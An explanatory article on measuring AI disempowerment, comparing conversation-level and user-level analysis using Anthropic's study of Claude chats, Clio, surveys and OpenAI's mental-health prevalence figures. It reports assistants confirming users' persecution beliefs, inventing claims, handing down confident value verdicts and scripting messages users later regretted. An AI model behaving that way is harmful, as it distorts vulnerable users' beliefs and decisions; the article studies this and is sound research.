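# Single conversations or whole user histories: the unit of analysis in research on AI disempowerment

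## What does disempowerment research measure, and why one conversation at a time?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for practical work like coding and writing, and increasingly for personal matters such as a quarrel with a partner, a worrying symptom, or whether to leave a job. Disempowerment researchers study whether this help weakens people's own judgment. Someone might come away with a false belief, adopt the assistant's view of right and wrong, or do something they would not have done alone.

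The unit of analysis in a disempowerment study is the thing researchers score and count. It can be the conversation, which is one chat thread from first message to last, or the user, whose conversations over weeks or months form an ordered series called the user trajectory. The choice matters because reliance on an assistant would normally grow over many sessions, while most of the evidence so far comes from conversations scored one at a time.

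*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study that set the terms for this research, rated about 1.5 million individual conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be undermining the user. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud are at the University of Toronto. They released the paper in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning later included it among its posters.

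### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues study situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user further in any of these directions.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort their picture of reality by misleading them about how well they would suit other roles. Their value judgment would be distorted if they started to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they care about. Their actions would be distorted if Claude drafted a cover letter that stressed qualifications they are unsure of and left out what drives them, and they sent it as written. This can happen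 even when their beliefs and priorities are undistorted.

The definition excludes some things that sound like disempowerment. Deference alone does not count, since children defer to parents without harm. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. A sailor who owns a GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars is no worse off in this sense. Sharma and colleagues focus on outcomes, and they state that someone can be disempowered in a given case while keeping every capacity they had before, like the job-seeker, who could have written a better letter unaided.

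### Potential and actualized disempowerment

A chat log rarely shows what a person's values are, so a reader can't say with confidence that the person has departed from them. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead a user to false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions against their values. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own illness. A doctor could use that position to harm a patient's autonomy, but holding it doesn't mean that any harm occurs.

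Actualized disempowerment means the conversation contains signs that such an effect has occurred. For example, a user may say they ended a relationship because of a theory the AI confirmed, or may return to the thread to complain that the message the AI wrote "wasn't me".

Each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential is rated none, mild, moderate or severe. For action, a mild case is a user who asks "should I send this now?" but still makes the decision. A moderate case is a user who repeatedly asks what to do on significant matters, and a severe case is one who hands over many decisions in several areas of life. For reality, the scale runs from an assistant that corrects misunderstandings to one that confirms delusions or makes things up.

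Sharma and colleagues also rate four conditions that do not count as disempowerment but may make it likelier. They call these amplifying factors:

- Authority projection: the user treats the AI as a superior guide, in extreme cases addressing it as "Master".
- Attachment: the user forms a strong emotional bond with it, as with a close friend or a romantic partner.
- Reliance and dependency: the user comes to need the assistant to get through daily life.
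- Vulnerability: the user is in distress, for instance in a mental health crisis or a major upheaval.

Disempowerment potential was mostly more common in conversations where these factors were more severe. Among conversations with such potential, signs of actualization were also mostly more common where the factors were more severe. The same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment from the same text, so some of this correlation may reflect how that model tends to rate.

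### From chat logs to rates

The sample is 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened them all and dropped those with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work. It also dropped conversations in which the user had malicious aims, on the grounds that an assistant should not empower people to pursue such aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

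A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every remaining conversation on the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors, using written descriptions of each level. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actualization. Finally, it wrote short structured summaries of what the user and the assistant had done, and these were clustered with a procedure taken from Clio.

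Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying chat logs without having staff read them, starts by extracting "facets" from each conversation, such as the language, the number of turns or a one-line summary of the request (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts these points into a chosen number of groups. Claude reads 50 summaries from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and short description that distinguish the group from its neighbors. When there are thousands of groups, Clio sorts them into broader categories in the same way, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen and work down.

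Clio protects privacy in several steps. The model is instructed to leave names and other identifying details out of its summaries. Clio then discards any cluster with too few distinct accounts or conversations. The model is also told to keep private information out of the cluster descriptions, and a final check by a model removes clusters that still contain some. Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations with an automated auditor, which found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They concede that this is an empirical result and not a formal guarantee, because mathematical protections such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text.

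Clio's basic record is a single conversation. The tool also counts how many accounts contributed to a cluster, and Anthropic's safety staff can trace the results of their own separate runs back to individual accounts. So the company has the information to connect one person's conversations, but rules on using it keep researchers from doing so.

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus 4.5's ratings against a human labeler's on 50 conversations, which with seven scales gives 350 ratings. The model matched the human exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. One-level errors still matter, because the rate of severe cases depends on the border between moderate and severe. Moderate action distortion potential is about fifty times as common as severe, so a model that wrongly rated one moderate case in fifty as severe would roughly double the severe count. The screening step probably makes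 the count too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, it threw out about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as high-precision estimates.

### The headline rates

The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives the other severe rates and a chart of the milder levels. The table lists these rates beside the actualized rates that Sharma and colleagues report.

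| Axis | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality (beliefs) | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at lower levels. Many people ask an assistant what to do or have it write a delicate message, but few hand over whole areas of their lives, at least within one conversation. The actualized rate for action distortion, 0.018%, is about as high as the severe rate. This is possible because the model also searched for signs of actualization among moderate cases. The actualized rates correspond to roughly 720 conversations for reality distortion and 270 for action distortion.

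Among the amplifying factors, severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance and dependency in 1 in 2,500, and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all traffic. An average over all uses of Claude is therefore a poor estimate for people who use it mainly for advice on their lives. Sharma and colleagues also note that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This figure counts conversations, and the study lacks the information needed to convert it into a number of people.

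The actualized cases are the least complete part of the study, because the model could find them only when users reported back in the same thread. In about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. In about 50 others, users had adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs and acted on them, and most went on believing them. Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound because a person who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to that conversation to say so. They also treat the absence of actualized cases for value judgments as a failure to detect them.

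### How the unit shaped the concept

Sharma and colleagues wanted, in principle, to measure every form of disempowerment, but they write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts". They are open about having narrowed their concept to fit this limit. They asked what it means to be empowered within a given situation, hence the word "situational". A prisoner and a millionaire have very different options, but either can understand their circumstances or be deceived about them.

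A single conversation can contain a whole disempowering event. When a user sends a former partner a message that Claude drafted, for example, one conversation can include the request, the draft, the sending and the regret. Other parts of the framework are harder to observe in one conversation. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that hold across situations and consistently guide a person's evaluations. One conversation usually shows one situation, so a rater who sees a user accept Claude's verdict on a spouse has no other situations to compare it with. This may partly explain why the study found potential for value judgment distortion but no actualized cases.

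The severity levels have a similar difficulty, because the upper ones describe habits. Moderate value judgment distortion potential applies to a user who "regularly" brings such questions to the AI, and severe to one who does so "systematically", but the model has to judge this from a single transcript. For reality distortion, its instructions give a rough guide: one problematic exchange in every five to ten messages is a clear pattern, while one in twenty or more generally isn't, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high. This guide defines a pattern as something that recurs within a thread, so a person who brings one such question to a new thread every morning can score low each time.

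The data also shaped the choice of amplifying factors. Sharma and colleagues picked the four because they stood out in early analyses and because "they could be identified from single conversation transcripts", though they note that the list is not exhaustive. The second criterion excluded factors visible only across weeks, such as a steady rise in how often someone consults the assistant. Reliance is one of the four, but the rater has to recognize it from what the user says or does in one conversation, such as saying "I can't get through my day without you" or sending 200 messages asking permission for small things. Some transcripts do contain evidence of other sessions. One cluster describes users who kept memory files and shared journals to preserve a beloved AI persona from one session to the next.

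The study measures change over time, but never for a known person. Within conversations, reality distortion potential mostly rose, while the potential for value judgment and action distortion mostly stayed level. To study longer-term trends, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. In a sample of more than 500,000 of them, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users might have become more willing to disclose distress, or different people might have started leaving ratings, and the two explanations can't be separated because the conversations aren't linked to individual users.

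In the same feedback, ratings depended heavily on when users gave them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential above average, but ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues call their reliance on single transcripts a "consequential" limitation. They write that researchers sometimes need context from other conversations to infer whether a user acted on advice. They also think the harm that single transcripts miss may be worse than the harm they show. Single instances may seem innocuous, but "repeated instances compound". A person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and may drift for years without noticing, as some people lose themselves in a relationship. For future work, they recommend user interviews, randomized trials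 and "multi-session transcript analysis to capture compounding effects".

Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss behavior that emerges over time. It adds that studying disempowerment at the user level could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns.

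## What can a single conversation not show?

When disempowerment builds up over weeks, the evidence is spread across many conversations or lies outside them. Users may become dependent on the AI, find their judgment gradually shifting, rely on the AI in more areas of life, or feel regret only later. Researchers could observe each of these, but a single transcript lacks the necessary evidence, for a different reason in each case.

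### Four processes that run across conversations

Dependence is hard to judge from a single conversation. In their instructions for rating reliance, Sharma and colleagues single out as critical the question of what happens when the AI is unavailable. To answer it, a researcher would want to see the person during an outage, after a message limit stops them, or in a week when they had decided to quit. A chat log covers only the times when the person was using the assistant, so the rater learns about the gaps only if the user mentions them. If someone swears off the assistant, lasts nine days, and returns with only a question about dinner, the transcript will not show that they tried to quit.

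Chats usually leave out a user's attempts to stop using a chatbot, but people describe those attempts, and how they went, elsewhere. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one on the dangers of AI and one on chatbot addiction. Of the posts sorted into themes, 153, or about 13%, were about relapse, recovery and support. One user had exchanged "almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot" and thought that staying with a single, consistent companion had strengthened the attachment. Another had deleted social media and AI apps and was trying to rebuild a routine around exercise and other people. The posts can't show how common the problem is, because people who post in an addiction forum have already concluded that they have one.

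Judgment drift is a gradual change in how a person forms beliefs or makes decisions, too small to notice in any one session. To see it, a researcher would compare how the same person handles the same sort of question at different dates, such as whether she gives her own view before asking and whether she ever disagrees with the answer. Raters in the Claude study are told to count questioning, counterevidence and expressions of doubt as pushback, and sustained pushback usually lowers the severity rating. But a user who accepts every answer in a chat in March may have argued with every answer in January, or may always have been agreeable, and the March chat would look the same in both cases. The rater has no earlier behavior to compare it with, and if the change was slow enough, the user may not be able to describe how she behaved before.

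Reliance can also spread across areas of life without deepening in any of them. Someone might ask an assistant about a rash on Monday, a quarrel with her sister on Tuesday and her savings on Thursday, opening a new chat each time. Each chat is an ordinary request for advice. A researcher could see the spread by listing everything she asked the assistant about over two months and comparing that list with the people and sources she used to consult.

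Friends and relatives sometimes see what a single conversation can't show. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 what dependence on a chatbot meant to them, and many answered by describing someone they knew. One described a person who asked AI every question instead of searching websites. Another knew a parent who had asked a chatbot to set the children's daily routine, including when they woke and went to bed. These observers knew the person in several settings and remembered what they had been like before.

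Regret is hardest to find in chat logs when it comes late. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only in the original thread, so they mostly found regret that came quickly, such as over a text to a former partner, who may answer within minutes. A decision to leave a job can take a year to look like a mistake, and by then the person may mention it in a different chat, tell a friend or tell nobody.

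The Reddit posts include delayed outcomes like these. Some users reported failure and embarrassment after submitting AI-generated work that contained made-up material. Others described distress that continued after they stopped using AI, when there were no new chats to rate. To connect such outcomes with the original advice, researchers would need to see the person's later conversations or ask the person.

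### How the severity scale describes a history

Like the ratings for value judgments, the ratings for action distortion potential and authority projection depend on words that ordinarily describe behavior over weeks or months. At the moderate level of action distortion potential, a user "regularly" delegates significant decisions, and at the severe level, the user hands over decisions "across domains". At the moderate level of authority projection, a user "regularly" places the AI's judgment above their own.

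Sharma and colleagues had to fit their severity levels to single conversations, and in their full instructions they do this partly by counting. For example, moderate action distortion potential typically requires three or more requests for direction within one conversation. But several of their examples of the upper levels still describe a history longer than one conversation.

| Rating | Example in the instructions | What one transcript would need to contain |
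|---|---|---|
| Severe value judgment distortion potential | Over 30 messages across several weeks on divorce, parenting, career, politics and money | One thread that the user kept open for weeks and used for every subject |
| Severe action distortion potential | Over 50 messages across weeks, delegating decisions on career, relationships, social life and self-care | One thread of the same kind |
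| Moderate reliance | 15 to 20 conversations over three months about conflict with a partner | The user's own account of the earlier conversations |
| Severe reliance | Daily use for four months, with panic during an outage | The user's own account of the months and the outage |

In their instructions for rating attachment, Sharma and colleagues write that the rater sees one transcript and no history, so it must infer patterns from what users say about their habits ("I keep coming back"), from repetition within the thread, or from a single very intense statement.

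Intensity and high stakes can raise the severity rating of a short chat. If a student asks once whether to study art or engineering, and the AI answers with great confidence that art leads to unemployment, that exchange alone can count as moderate value judgment distortion potential. One statement of existential dependence can count as severe attachment. The scale works less well for a person who often asks about ordinary things in a calm tone.

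Many of the severe cases the study describes come from long threads. The summaries include threads of 30 to 50 or more exchanges for users whose persecution beliefs Claude confirmed, 15 to 200 or more for those who sought verdicts on a romantic partner, and 40 to 300 or more for compulsive reliance. The worst cases may simply occur in long threads, or raters may be able to recognize a pattern only once a thread is long enough to contain one. These explanations can't be distinguished by rating conversations separately.

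### Forty short chats

In an invented case, a woman called Nora opens four chats a week about her boyfriend for ten weeks, 40 in all. Each chat has three messages from her and three from the assistant.

In the first two weeks, she makes her own judgments and asks for help with the wording, as in "He was wrong to cancel, and my friend Ana agrees. How do I tell him without starting a fight?" A rater would therefore score these eight chats as "none."

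In weeks three to five, she asks the AI for a verdict, for example "Was he wrong to cancel? Ana thinks I'm overreacting." It answers firmly, and she sometimes argues with the answer. Twelve chats fit the description of mild value judgment distortion potential, because each contains one confident judgment on a minor matter.

In the last five weeks, she stops giving her own opinions in the chats and no longer mentions Ana. She asks, "He cancelled again. Should I answer tonight or wait until tomorrow?" and does what the assistant suggests. A single request for direction on a small decision counts as mild action distortion potential, and she makes one in each of the remaining twenty chats.

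Rated separately, each of Nora's chats is none or mild. If she had typed the same words into one thread, it would hold 240 messages, with 32 requests for a verdict or a decision, about one in every seven or eight messages. Sharma and colleagues treat that density as a clearly problematic pattern. One of their examples of a moderate rating is a 12-message conversation in which the user asks whether to text someone, what to say and how long to wait before replying. Their examples of severe ratings include a user who asks more than 40 times in one conversation whether they are a good person, and a user who spends over 50 messages seeking the AI's view at every turn on whether to leave a partner. Nora's thread could plausibly be rated severe too. Her questions are less serious than whether to leave a partner, so a rater might choose moderate instead, but would hardly call the thread mild.

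The short chats might not score low either. One request in six messages is dense by the study's guide, so a rater who went by density alone could call some of them moderate. But under the instructions for action distortion, raters typically look for three requests in a conversation, which makes a low score more likely.

The long thread would also show the order of events. A rater could see that Nora gave opinions in the first 48 messages and none in the last 120, a pattern that judgment drift would produce. But the rater would know only what she typed. She may still talk to Ana every evening but no longer mention it. She may have learned that short questions get useful answers. Or she may have lost the habit of working out what she thinks before she asks. The text is consistent with all three explanations, and someone would have to ask Nora which is true.

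Nora would probably score none for reliance even with her conversations joined. In the study's example, a user who had 15 to 20 conversations about a partner said, "I don't know what I'd do without your help". Nora has twice as many conversations and never says anything like that.

### Where one conversation ends and the next begins

Nora's low ratings depend on her opening a new chat each time. Someone who kept one thread going for months might receive a much higher rating for the same behavior. The product also shapes these habits. Some users described by Sharma and colleagues worried about message limits and about losing a conversation, so not every new thread is a choice. If a provider lowered its limit on thread length, the number of severe ratings could fall without any change in how people used the assistant.

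Memory features also blur the boundary, because the assistant carries details from earlier chats into a new one. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) that a user at interaction 500 is responding to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one they met at interaction 10, because their own earlier messages have helped shape it. They therefore treat the relationship between user and chatbot, rather than the individual alone, as the central unit of analysis. Their paper is a conceptual framework with no new data, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

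A single transcript can be hard to interpret when the assistant has memory. Suppose Nora types "he did it again", and her assistant replies that this is the fourth time and that he doesn't respect her. A rater who sees only this chat can't tell whether the assistant is relying on what Nora reported earlier or made the claim up. Memory also gives Nora a good reason to stop stating her view, because the assistant may already have it stored. Her silence could then be a sign of judgment drift or just a way to save typing.

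Sharma and colleagues also suggest that models which retain knowledge of a user's values could make distortion less likely. An assistant with a record of Nora's early chats could remind her that she used to have firm opinions about being let down, and ask whether she still holds them. A rater would need those chats to judge whether the reminder was accurate.

Linking all the chats from one account would reconnect Nora's split threads, but an account is not always one person. Someone with separate accounts for work and home looks like two light users, while a couple who share a login look like one person with an unusually wide range of concerns.

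People who use several assistants are harder to study, because each provider sees only its own conversations with them. This may matter, since some users in the Claude data who believed they had a cosmic mission cited answers from other AI platforms as further evidence for it. Each provider would see only its own assistant agree with the user, even if several had agreed. But asking a second assistant can also be a sensible way to check an answer. To distinguish checking from seeking confirmation, a researcher would need to know what the person did when the assistants disagreed.

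Even with a complete user history, researchers have to account for changes the provider makes. Fabes and colleagues point out that a silent model update or a new paywall can alter the relationship without the user realizing that anyone made a decision. If Nora had become more deferential in the week of an update, researchers could not tell from her history alone whether she or the assistant had changed.

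### What one conversation can show

A long conversation may serve fairly well as a short user history for studying beliefs about reality, since reality distortion potential mostly rose within conversations. This finding comes from 132 cluster summaries, covering 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 code for how the conversations developed. Typically, a user asked the AI to confirm a suspicion, the AI did, and the user then made a larger claim based on it and asked again.

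The finding that conversations about value judgments (141 summaries, 7,883 conversations) and actions (235 summaries, 13,172 conversations) tend to stay level comes from the same kind of coding, and many of the conversations about actions did escalate. The researchers suggest that people who want directions come back for each new decision, rather than handing over larger and larger decisions within one conversation.

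A persecution theory can grow from a doubt into a conspiracy in one sitting, because each message builds on the last, so a rater who reads one conversation can often follow it. Someone who asks what to text, week after week, has no need to escalate within any one chat. If that person is delegating more over time, the growth would probably show between chats, as more frequent questions or questions about bigger things. A rater who sees no escalation within individual chats therefore can't tell whether the person's delegation is steady or rising across them.

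The finding about escalation also has a weakness, because the model coded descriptions of groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that these descriptions were not always faithful to the transcripts. The users in a group may be described as escalating even if some of them did not.

Users sometimes state their dependence outright. In the conversations that the model rated moderate or severe for reliance, people wrote "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asked whether to shower or eat first. Some kept coming back after they had said they would manage on their own. One example in the rating instructions, about a user who has the AI check important emails, includes the line "Starting with work emails, now everything", so a rater can tell that the reliance grew without seeing the earlier chats.

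Such statements can contain information that a usage log cannot. In about a quarter of the cases of moderate or severe reliance, by the study's estimate, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. A count of Nora's chats would show that she opened 40, but not whether she had anyone else to talk to, which she could reveal in one frank message. But users can only write about problems they have noticed, so these statements will miss people whose judgment has drifted without their knowledge.

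### More use is not the same as disempowerment

A person's use of an AI assistant can increase for many innocent reasons. Someone who goes from one chat a week to five a day may have started a programming course, or may have found that the assistant is quicker than a search engine. Sharma and colleagues warn their raters that "extensive use does not equal dependency", and they say that long conversations, multiple sessions and questions across many areas of life are not evidence of it. A researcher who linked one person's chats and only counted them would be measuring the amount of use, which the study deliberately excludes as evidence of dependency.

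Losing a skill need not count as disempowerment either. Milton and colleagues questioned young adults, including a programmer who used to write all their own code but now spent more time reviewing what a chatbot wrote, and who noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy. The programmer also mentioned a pressure to move faster, which meant that hours of unaided work on a problem brought little return. Like the sailor who relies on GPS, this person is not disempowered as long as they still see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Another respondent felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. This person could have the same usage chart as the programmer but is much closer to being disempowered, since anyone who can't decide alone will find it hard to act on their own values.

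Still, Milton and colleagues found that patterns over time were more informative than session length. Between June and August 2025, they recruited people who used a chatbot at least once a week, through an internal newsletter for interns and the survey platform Prolific. They asked respondents how long ago they had started using chatbots, how their use had changed, how often they used them, and how long they used them in one sitting. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they were dependent. The 74 who agreed somewhat or strongly formed the dependent group, and the other 216 were the comparison group.

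Only frequency and change over time clearly separated the groups. The typical dependent respondent used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the typical respondent in the other group used them several times a week and said their use had increased a little. Self-rated dependence correlated with frequency at 0.53 and with change over time at 0.35. Session length did not pass the researchers' tests, and they contrast this with laws in some US states that require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours of use. Someone like Nora, who has four six-message chats a week, would never see such a warning.

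The researchers counted a difference between the groups only if its standardized effect size was above 0.7, so they could have missed a modest link with session length. Respondents also saw frequent use as part of dependence, so those who used chatbots often would tend to call themselves dependent, and the correlation between the two is partly a matter of definition. Because each person filled in the questionnaire only once, the figures for change over time rely on memory. Milton and colleagues say that the findings are not enough to justify immediate policy changes and that their sample does not represent all young adults.

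Their other main result is that people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence, including one about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when they can't use a chatbot. The raters of Claude conversations also look for distress or dysfunction without the assistant, so they would probably have rated many of these respondents' reliance as none or mild. The respondents may use the word "dependent" loosely, for a habit they could drop without much trouble. Or there may be a milder kind of dependence, in which people always ask a chatbot first but feel little distress because one is nearly always available.

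## How does the choice of unit change the numbers?

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The share of users affected depends on how those conversations are spread over people. If every user had 100 conversations, it could be as low as 1 in 1,300, if all of an affected user's conversations were severe, or as high as 1 in 13, if only one was.

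### From conversations to users

Suppose every user has 100 conversations and the rating model flags 1 conversation in 1,300 as severe. If every conversation independently carries the same risk, the chance that none of a user's 100 conversations is flagged is (1 − 1/1,300)^100, or about 92.6%. About 7.4% of users would then have at least one flagged conversation.

Now suppose the flagged conversations belong to a few people, and the model flags half of each affected user's conversations. The average is still 100/1,300, or about 0.077, flagged conversations per user. Each affected user has 50 flagged conversations, so the share of affected users is 0.077/50, or 0.15% (1 user in 650). The rate per conversation is unchanged, but the number of affected people is 48 times smaller.

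Both results follow from one formula:

share of users affected = (conversations per user × rate per conversation) ÷ (flagged conversations per affected user)

A study that scores conversations separately provides only the rate. The table holds that rate at 1 in 1,300 conversations and the number of conversations per user at 100, and varies the last term.

| Flagged conversations per affected user | Share of users affected |
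|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% (1 in 13) |
| 5 | 1.5% (1 in 65) |
| 20 | 0.38% (1 in 260) |
| 50 | 0.15% (1 in 650) |
| 100 | 0.077% (1 in 1,300) |

If every user had the same risk, the figures would be close to those in the top row, because few users would be flagged twice by chance. To find the right row, researchers would need to know how many users had one flagged conversation, how many had two, and so on.

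There is some reason to expect clustering, because disempowerment potential depends heavily on the topic and people differ in what they use an assistant for. Anthropic also writes that the patterns most often involve users who "actively and repeatedly" seek Claude's guidance on emotionally charged decisions, though the study could detect repetition only within a thread. Any clustering would push the share of affected users below 7.4%, but the published figures don't show how far.

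A lower share of affected users isn't necessarily better, because the flagged conversations may be concentrated in fewer people. With equal risk, about 1 user in 14,000 has three or more flagged conversations, while in the clustered case 1 in 650 does. An invented statistic can also count as severe reality distortion potential, but someone who receives one once may be no worse off a month later, so for that kind of error the number of people who meet it at least once may be what matters. Dependence and judgment drift involve repetition, so a small group with dozens of flagged conversations each would be more worrying than a large group with one each.

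A user rate also needs a stated time period. If every conversation carried the same risk, 10 conversations per user would give 0.77% of users affected, and 1,000 conversations would give 54%. So the share of users affected in a week can't be compared with the share affected in a year, even for the same product.

Counting the accounts behind the roughly 1,140 severe conversations in Anthropic's sample would show how concentrated they are among users only if the sample contained most of each person's conversations. If it held 1 conversation in 100, a user with 50 flagged conversations would have, on average, half a flagged conversation in the sample. About 40% of such users would have any flagged conversations in the sample, and those users would average about 1.3 each. The flags would look thinly spread even though they were heavily clustered.

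The remedy is to choose users at random and then take all of their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled both conversations and users from the 2024 logs of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They took about 1,000 random conversations from each day to describe the traffic. To describe people, they took all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 selected users had between April and September. They used anonymized identifiers and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

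### OpenAI's paired figures

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives rates for both users and messages. It estimates how many people show signs of mental health emergencies or heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. The post does not rate disempowerment, although emotional attachment resembles one of the amplifying factors in the Claude study.

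| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also ideation) | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The share of users flagged for psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages flagged, and for attachment it is five times. The user share is higher because one flagged message is enough to count a person, while that person's unflagged messages lower the message share.

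By the formula from the previous section, the message share in each pair divided by the user share equals the number of flagged messages per flagged user divided by the number of messages an average user sends. For attachment, this ratio is one fifth. The post doesn't say how many messages an average user sends, but if it were 25 a week, a flagged user would send about five messages a week that show attachment.

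The two percentages also give a rough test of whether flagged messages cluster in particular users. If every message carried the same 0.03% risk, people would have to send about five messages a week for the user share to be 0.15%. At 25 messages a week, the share would be 0.75%. So unless ChatGPT users send very few messages, the signs of attachment are concentrated in fewer people than chance would produce. But five such messages from one person could come from one long evening or from five separate days. OpenAI reports shares of users and messages but not of conversations, so its figures can't show whether people return to the same behavior in new chats.

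Two of the three pairs give less reliable ratios than they seem to. The suicide figures use different definitions. OpenAI counts users whose conversations include explicit indicators of planning or intent, but counts messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent. The broader definition for messages raises their share, so the ratio between the two figures means little. For psychosis or mania, rounding makes the ratio imprecise. The reported 0.01% of messages could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the number of flagged messages per flagged user could be anywhere from one fifteenth to nearly one quarter of an average user's weekly message total.

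OpenAI also notes that some users appear in more than one category. The total share with any of these signs is therefore between 0.15% and 0.37%. Because the signs are rare, OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One false alarm is enough to put a user in the count, so the error grows with the number of messages checked per person.

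The Decoder, a news site on AI, multiplied the percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users and estimated that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show signs of emotional dependence. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it could approach 7.8%, or more than 60 million people. So even when the unit is the user, a weekly figure covers only a short part of each user's history. To distinguish a lasting state from a passing one, OpenAI would have to publish how many of the users flagged in one week are flagged again in the next.

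OpenAI has not updated the shares in its later posts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. At the October shares, that would be about 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of attachment, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) acknowledges that some risks emerge only across separate conversations, each of which can look harmless. It describes short notes, kept for a limited time and used in rare high-risk cases, that carry facts relevant to a serious safety concern from one conversation into later ones. However, OpenAI has published no prevalence figures that follow users from one week to the next.

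### Why heavy users dominate a sample of conversations

A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users. Someone with 140 conversations in a month is 70 times as likely to supply a given conversation in the sample as someone with two. The table describes an invented service with 1,000 users and 5,000 conversations a month.

| Group | Users | Conversations each | Share of users | Share of conversations |
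|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 2 | 90% | 36% |
| Regular | 90 | 20 | 9% | 36% |
| Heavy | 10 | 140 | 1% | 28% |

Ten people account for more than a quarter of the conversations. Users have five conversations on average, but a conversation picked at random comes from a user who has, on average, 47.

The choice of unit changes the measured rate whenever heavy users behave differently from others, and the result can be too high or too low. The two hypothetical cases below have the same 1,000 users but different rates of flagged conversations.

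| | Heavy users mostly seek personal advice | Heavy users mostly write code |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among light users | 1% | 4% |
| Rate among regular users | 2% | 2% |
| Rate among heavy users | 10% | 0% |
| Rate over all conversations | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of users' own rates | 1.2% | 3.8% |

The rate over all conversations correctly describes what the assistant does on a typical occasion, but not what a typical user experiences. As a measure of the typical user's experience, it is more than three times too high in the advice case and too low by almost half in the coding case. It is unclear which way the published rates err, because they combine two kinds of heavy user: people doing software development, which makes up much of Claude's traffic, and people who talk to Claude for hours about a breakup.

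Hicke and Tomlinson found that most people used Bing Copilot on only a few days, with a long tail of more active users that ended in a small minority who used it on 50 days or more. A random sample would have included few people from that tail, so the researchers drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more. Before comparing the groups, they averaged each person's conversations within a day, then over that person's days, and then over people, so that a user with 30 conversations in one day would not count 30 times.

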